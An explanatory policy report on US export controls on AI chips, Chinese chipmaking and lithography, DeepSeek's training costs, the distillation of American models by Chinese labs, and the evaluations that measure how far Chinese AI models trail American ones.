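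Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone at the end of August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. The firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made its processor with a 7-nanometre process. The 2022 rules had restricted American equipment for processes of 16 nanometres or finer. Many commentators took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

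SMIC had in fact been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the controls, and TechInsights had found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. The phone surprised people who believed that so fine a process required extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern on silicon, and the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

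line width = 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A lithography machine's numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light it can focus. SMIC's best machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which lets them print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV machines, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. Despite the name, the finest lines in a 7-nanometre process are about 20 nanometres wide. One DUV exposure is too coarse for that, but engineers can build up the pattern in several slightly offset exposures. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018.

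Each extra exposure takes time and can add defects. CSIS's sources estimated in early 2025 that SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and that only about a fifth of Huawei's large AI chips worked fully. They blamed this more on a shortage of American etching, deposition and inspection tools than on lithography.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI chips SMIC could make. A wafer holds about 80 of the dies, or pieces of silicon, used in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and about 16 of them would work. If SMIC had used every 7-nanometre wafer for these chips, it would have produced about 320,000 good dies a month. The Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of assembled chips fail, which leaves about 120,000 working chips a month. The true number was lower because SMIC also used some of the wafers for phone processors.

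Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had also made more than two million Ascend dies for companies secretly acting for Huawei, in violation of the controls. With the same assembly losses, these would be enough for about 750,000 chips, equal to six months of SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output. Anyone who judged SMIC by the number of Huawei chips in China would therefore have overestimated what SMIC could make.

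The chips were also hard to use. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running a finished model, but was unattractive for training one. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, peaks at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) at low precision. Nvidia's Rubin can reach 50, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, if SMIC can make them.

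### Forecasts about Chinese lithography

CSIS expected that without EUV machines, SMIC would be stuck at 7 nanometres, or a flawed 5-nanometre process, for many years. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into plasma and give off light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine focuses it with extremely precise mirrors. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies ASML's mirrors, which take months to make and align.

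ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that the ban on exporting EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. In 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to build an EUV machine. That December Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early in the year. According to Jacobs's summary of the findings, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had helped to copy the company's technology, partly with components from second-hand machines. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

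The prototype came sooner than outsiders had expected, but it does not refute Fouquet's first forecast, which was about how far behind China would be. Producing the light, making one working chip and making millions of them at a reasonable cost are separate achievements, and forecasters often do not say which they mean. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. If China took the same 18 years from the Shenzhen prototype, it would sell its first such chips in 2043.

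The project should move faster than that because it has a follower's advantage. *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*, a Korean news article by 최, quotes Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, who thinks the only question is when China will build the machine. He points out that China is not starting from zero, because commercial EUV already exists. But knowing that EUV works does not give China the mirrors, and its optics were still well short of Zeiss's.

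In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that the light source fell far short of commercial requirements, and that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the announcement might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were futile. He recalled that China had earlier announced a less advanced lithography machine, and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Such claims, like Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, are weak evidence of what a machine can do.

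Chinese companies have made more progress with DUV machines. In July 2026 a state-owned company reportedly began producing them, with plans to deliver five that year and about 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent, although analysts at JPMorgan Chase expected little medium-term effect on its business. The flagship Chinese machine relied on Zeiss lenses, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

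### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by about 600 billion dollars in one day. Many people had concluded that a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models for 5.6 million dollars, and that the world would need fewer chips.

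The figure comes from DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and covers V3 only. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which refines its behaviour | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
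| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said plainly that this total left out its earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The table does include post-training, although CSIS writes that the figure left it out. The total also assumed a rent of two dollars an hour, so it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek or High-Flyer had spent on chips. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that the group later had 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and had spent 1.63 billion dollars on servers. If so, the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster were about 4 per cent of the newer stock.

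Some commentators thought DeepSeek had made up its results, but anyone could check whether the GPU-hours were plausible. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, an unremarkable rate that is about a sixth of an H800's peak at 8-bit precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) similarly estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and concludes that DeepSeek's training still followed the scaling laws.

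V3 was still very efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model with comparable or worse performance, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 used, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. The saving therefore came mainly from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Other researchers had published that design years before, and DeepSeek's achievement was to make it work so well at that size.

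### Did the controls fail?

On one reading, DeepSeek showed that the controls had failed and even backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that the United States had inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation by limiting China's access to chips. The best evidence for this is that many of V3's techniques suit chips that exchange data slowly, and the H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100. Scarcity clearly influenced what DeepSeek worked on.

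It is harder to show that scarcity made Chinese AI advance faster. CSIS notes that every leading laboratory was already trying to use less compute, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls. Nobody knows how far DeepSeek would have got with more chips. The controls may also have helped American companies directly, because Nvidia could not meet demand and each chip it did not sell to China went to another customer.

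On the other reading, the controls limit Chinese developers, but only after a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is not evidence of what a ban on those chips would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the ban on advanced chips was. He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

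Liang knew DeepSeek's constraints better than any outsider. A company short of chips has a reason to complain about the ban, but Liang complained six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, while denying that he needed investors.

If scarcity mainly produces efficiency, Chinese laboratories should keep pace as American computing clusters grow. If the controls work with a delay, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind as their H800s age, because American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods to many more chips. CSIS expected the controls to have most effect over the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in compute. But this has been difficult to test because Chinese developers kept finding other sources of chips.

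### Smuggled and rented chips

| Source of compute | What happened |
|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | The United States allowed sales until October 2023 |
| H20, a weaker chip for China | Nvidia sold about a million in 2024. Washington restricted sales in April 2025 and later relented, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them |
| H200, a much stronger chip | Since January 2026 Washington has considered each sale individually |
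| Huawei chips from TSMC | Washington tightened the rules in January 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | Large-scale smuggling began by early 2024 |
| Chips rented abroad | Washington has required licences for large rentals since November 2026 |

While Nvidia could sell the H800 in China, buyers had little reason to smuggle. After the US banned those sales, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than 100 million dollars. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find what they expected. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network dealing in at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100s and H200s. Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips, so estimates of Chinese compute have to include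 a guess at their number.

Renting computing capacity was simpler and appeared to be legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. DeepSeek was an exception, training in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled.

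On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this route, effective three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to put chips in a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. A company renting that many could repeat V3's training in about five months, but newer flagship models are much larger. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

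American policy loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption against selling the H200 to China, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States. BIS argued in *News and Updates* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. A forecast that chips will limit Chinese AI therefore depends partly on what Washington will allow.

### Distillation and the argument over copying

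Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In the simplest form, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. More powerful forms need the stronger model's internal data, such as the probability it gives to every possible next word. A company that buys access to a rival's model sees only text, and American developers often hide much of the model's reasoning.

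Developers routinely distil their own models. OpenAI made a smaller version of its GPT-4o in this way, and DeepSeek used an R1 model to improve V3. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Early DeepSeek models sometimes answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. CSIS thought the evidence quite strong. But the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could have picked up the phrase from ordinary training data. DeepSeek later told reviewers for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model's web data would have included text written by AI.

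Since then American companies have published evidence from their own records. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks, according to Lawfare. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

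On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, they also said distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones and had reduced the companies' research and computing costs.

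The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. In July, Moonshot said its Kimi K3 model had improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. That does not rule out distillation elsewhere at the company, and one person familiar with Moonshot later told Reuters that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use.

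The companies' records are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, because the number of exchanges measures effort, not results. If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion, less than 3 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A small amount of excellent data can still matter a lot in post-training, which took only about 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours, but it cannot replace pretraining, which gives a model most of its basic abilities. In April the White House itself said that the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

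An experiment could measure the effect of distillation more directly. Several Chinese developers publish their base models, the versions that exist before post-training. Researchers could train one copy of a base model with answers from an American model and another copy without them, use the same compute for both, and compare the two on new problems. Testing the base model alone would also help, since distillation during post-training cannot explain what the model could already do. This would not separate the effects perfectly, because distilled text can also get into pretraining data. Developers' training records would provide stronger evidence, but outsiders do not have them.

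These two assumptions recall American views of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Analysts expected a shortage of uranium ore to delay the bomb, and many people later attributed it to spies. But the compute needed to match the best AI models keeps growing, unlike the fixed amount of uranium needed for a first bomb. A laboratory that distils also needs continuing access to its rivals' newest models, while a stolen bomb design stays useful.

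### The delays of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American measures against distillation and rented chips began to overlap. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times in late November, reported that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rental rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

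Tom's Hardware attributed Z.AI's delay to reduced access to chips. The rental rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November, when Z.AI was already due to release the model. Distillation safeguards are a more plausible cause, but the evidence is one anonymous person's statement about one late model, and AI developers often miss their deadlines.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the two measures should affect different stages of development. Safeguards against distillation mainly hamper post-training, so their effect should appear first, as slower updates to existing models. Limits on rented compute hamper the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need, so their effect should appear later. If updates slow while new flagship models arrive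 on time, that would be evidence that distillation mattered more than compute.

Chinese developers are already adapting, which will make the results harder to interpret. Moonshot has sought to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks that moving to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

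## Measuring how far Chinese AI models trail, 2025 to December 2026

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run and test them. By contrast, analysts of Soviet aircraft had to wait for a defecting pilot to bring them one. An American government centre, a British institute and several private groups now test Chinese models, often within weeks of release, but they still disagree about how far behind China is. Measurements of the gap in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to eight months, and some of the widest differences concerned the same model.

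### How CAISI scores a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested until then. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia chips in the cloud, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

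To combine the results, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method from psychological testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The logistic function gives a model a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a better chance when its ability is higher. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the domains equally and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare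 models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale like the one for rating chess players. Each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The difference is 460 points:

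ratio of the odds = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

What a 14-fold difference in odds means in practice depends on how hard the task is.

| Task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for V4 | 10% | 61% |
| Even for V4 | 50% | 93% |
| Easy for V4 | 90% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between about 11 and 18.

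### From a score to a lag of eight months

To turn V4's score into a lag, CAISI looked for the time when the best American models were at the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, some eight months before V4 appeared. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the scores of the best American and Chinese models over time, and these too were roughly eight months apart. (This is a lag, and it does not predict the catch-up time.)

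The margin of error in V4's score has little effect on this result. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by only about two weeks. Random error in the scores is therefore unlikely to be the reason when other evaluators' estimates differ from CAISI's by several months.

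### The British study and the Epoch series

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only cyber capabilities. For each Chinese model, it looked for an older closed model (one that customers can use only through its developer) with similar results and counted the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier.

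The second kind of test used simulated company networks, which a model had to attack in many steps without help. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treated the networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

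CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 that month. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The British institute had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, so the two governments' testers agreed closely on similar skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the overall lag about six months.

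Epoch AI tracks the lag over time using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by a method like CAISI's but also accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and found the last day when the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145. The first American model to score more than a point above that was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April and scored nearly 147, so the lag was about seven and a half months.

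Over the whole series, the lag ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven. The longest lag was the time Chinese developers took to surpass GPT-4.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops. An estimate made on the day of a strong Chinese release, when news coverage is heaviest, will therefore usually be lower than the average over the year.

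In 2026 Epoch AI measured a slightly different lag, between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lag averaged four months from January to late May. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag in the same data was six months.

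Epoch's newest figure covers only cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its main evidence came from Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers. K3 had beaten the two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In Arena's general text ranking, it had placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

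Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

On 23 July 2026, the government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In one test, models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. K3 produced no full exploits, while the best cyber models produced 20 on average. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

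The way K3 was hosted allowed only a few tests, so these results are preliminary. K3's failure on all 41 exploit tasks is still hard to explain as bad luck, because a model able to solve 7 per cent of such tasks would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty. K3's true success rate was probably below 7 per cent, compared with nearly half for the best models. The network result is harder to interpret because the steps come in sequence, and a model that gets stuck on one never attempts the rest. Reaching step 17 therefore does not mean K3 is about half as capable as its rivals.

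The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days older, giving a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the Epoch index, a preliminary calculation placed K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March, giving a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

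Agentic work and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. The Epoch calculation included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Moonshot's own announcement had reported results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work and none tested cyber skills. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

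Axios was right that K3 had caught up with recent American models on some tasks that many people pay for, but one day of rankings was not enough to support the claim that the lead was gone. Axios itself noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems coming. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models.

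Based on existing trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the general level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. Anthropic had announced that model in April 2026 and given only selected users access to it. A Chinese model acquired one of its skills much sooner. In late September, five months after the announcement, the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber exploits without human help. This does not refute the forecast, which concerned general ability, but it shows that the average gap can be a poor guide to a particular danger.

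### Percentages and forecasts

On the day of the joint cyber test, Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, reported that the performance gap between Chinese and American models was 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was 3 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind the October figure, which come from the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

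This capability gap comes from one benchmark, and converting it into months requires knowing when American models first scored 81.1. It also compares only the best model from each country. Just three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea warned that such rankings shift.

In late November, press reports suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Tom's Hardware started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models trailed by three to six months, and reasoned that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine. The nine-month figure is therefore a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for a measurement.

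The same article gives current scores on the Artificial Analysis index: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The gap was much smaller in August, when *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported 60 for both GLM-5.3 and K3, and 63 for Claude Opus 5. But Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime, adding among other things a measure of how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. American companies also released stronger models, and the totals alone do not show how much each change contributed to the wider gap.

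| Estimate | Date | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
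| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, two indexes | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best models on LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

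### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks probably matters most. The next table uses CAISI's scores to show V4's shortfall as a percentage of GPT-5.5's score, a method Bloomberg Intelligence applied to LiveBench. CAISI did not calculate these percentages.

| Domain | GPT-5.5 | V4 | V4's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| Natural sciences | 88% | 82% | 6% |
| Software engineering | 80% | 59% | 26% |
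| Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Average of the five | 83% | 63% | 24% |

Anyone could truthfully report from this one evaluation that China was either 2 or 55 per cent behind. The mathematics gap is small partly because both models solved nearly every problem, which left GPT-5.5 little room to score higher. Averages also hide some of the difference in ability, because tasks that both models always solve or always fail pull their averages together. A 14-fold difference in the odds of solving a single task can therefore look modest in the totals.

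The same pattern appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It scored 93 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly better than GPT-5, but 40 per cent on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored nearly 74. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of 447 models, compared three measures of the gap between the countries' best models, which ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent.

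Public benchmarks are also a problem because developers can train for them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild forms of this as standard practice across many laboratories, some of which buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which included tests that nobody could have trained for, put it six months further back. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so it thinks its own estimates may understate the lag.

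On the public software benchmark CAISI used, V4 scored 74 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81, but on a private one CAISI had built, it scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini showed almost the same drop as V4, from 73 to 41. The private benchmark may be harder for weaker models, or developers in both countries may train for the public one. SPAR's data fit the second explanation. Developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies, though a comparison of 194 pairs of scores could have missed a small difference.

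Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to get the best performance from a model. CAISI gave models up to a million tokens on its private software and cyber tasks, and half a million on the public software benchmark. It noted that its scores on the public benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of this limit. The British institute allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and V4 still matched the same older models, so the limit explains little of the British result. But the institute had not tuned its setup for the open-weight models, and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

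Equal token budgets also ignore price. On tasks that both models always solved, the British institute paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4. Someone with a fixed sum to spend could give V4 far more attempts, which would help on any task that it sometimes solves. In the joint test of K3, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum performance, which an ordinary customer would not get.

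All the lags in months are counted from release dates, which may differ considerably from the dates when developers finished their models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that the lag looked shorter than two months in the spring because Kimi K2.6 had narrowly beaten Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview internally in February, about six weeks before announcing it, and the commenter guessed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for these delays, the commenter put the true lag at about six months.

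That adjustment depends on a guess about Moonshot. Chinese developers also hold models back. For example, Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of cybersecurity risk. If both sides wait equally long before release, the delays cancel out. If American companies wait longer, a lag based on release dates understates the real gap.

None of these estimates includes unreleased models. Epoch points out that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, and scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong in July because American companies were holding back their best models. A Chinese company or government laboratory could be doing the same. An analyst who compares only released models assumes that both sides are holding back about the same amount.

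### The evaluators' own interests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. CAISI's work does have a political purpose, since President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When CAISI released the first of these in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

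CAISI had already answered part of this criticism in its report on V4, stating that it had committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance and had not chosen any on the basis of results. This is a useful safeguard, because an evaluator who picks benchmarks afterwards can produce almost any gap. But CAISI could still have chosen domains that favoured American models without looking at V4's results, because it had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks. Outsiders also cannot repeat the private tests.

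Other measurements are a better check on bias, and they mostly support CAISI's findings. CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the British one, and its overall lags of six and eight months are close to Epoch's long-run average of seven. CAISI also reported in July that the best Chinese model was only four months behind on cyber tasks, which an agency determined to show American dominance would be unlikely to do.

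The disagreement about whether the gap is widening may also arise partly because some measures are in months and others in points. If American models start to improve faster, a constant lag of eight months will mean a growing difference in points. CAISI describes a steady lag, writing that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months. The Artificial Analysis index also cannot go above 100, so it compresses differences near the top.

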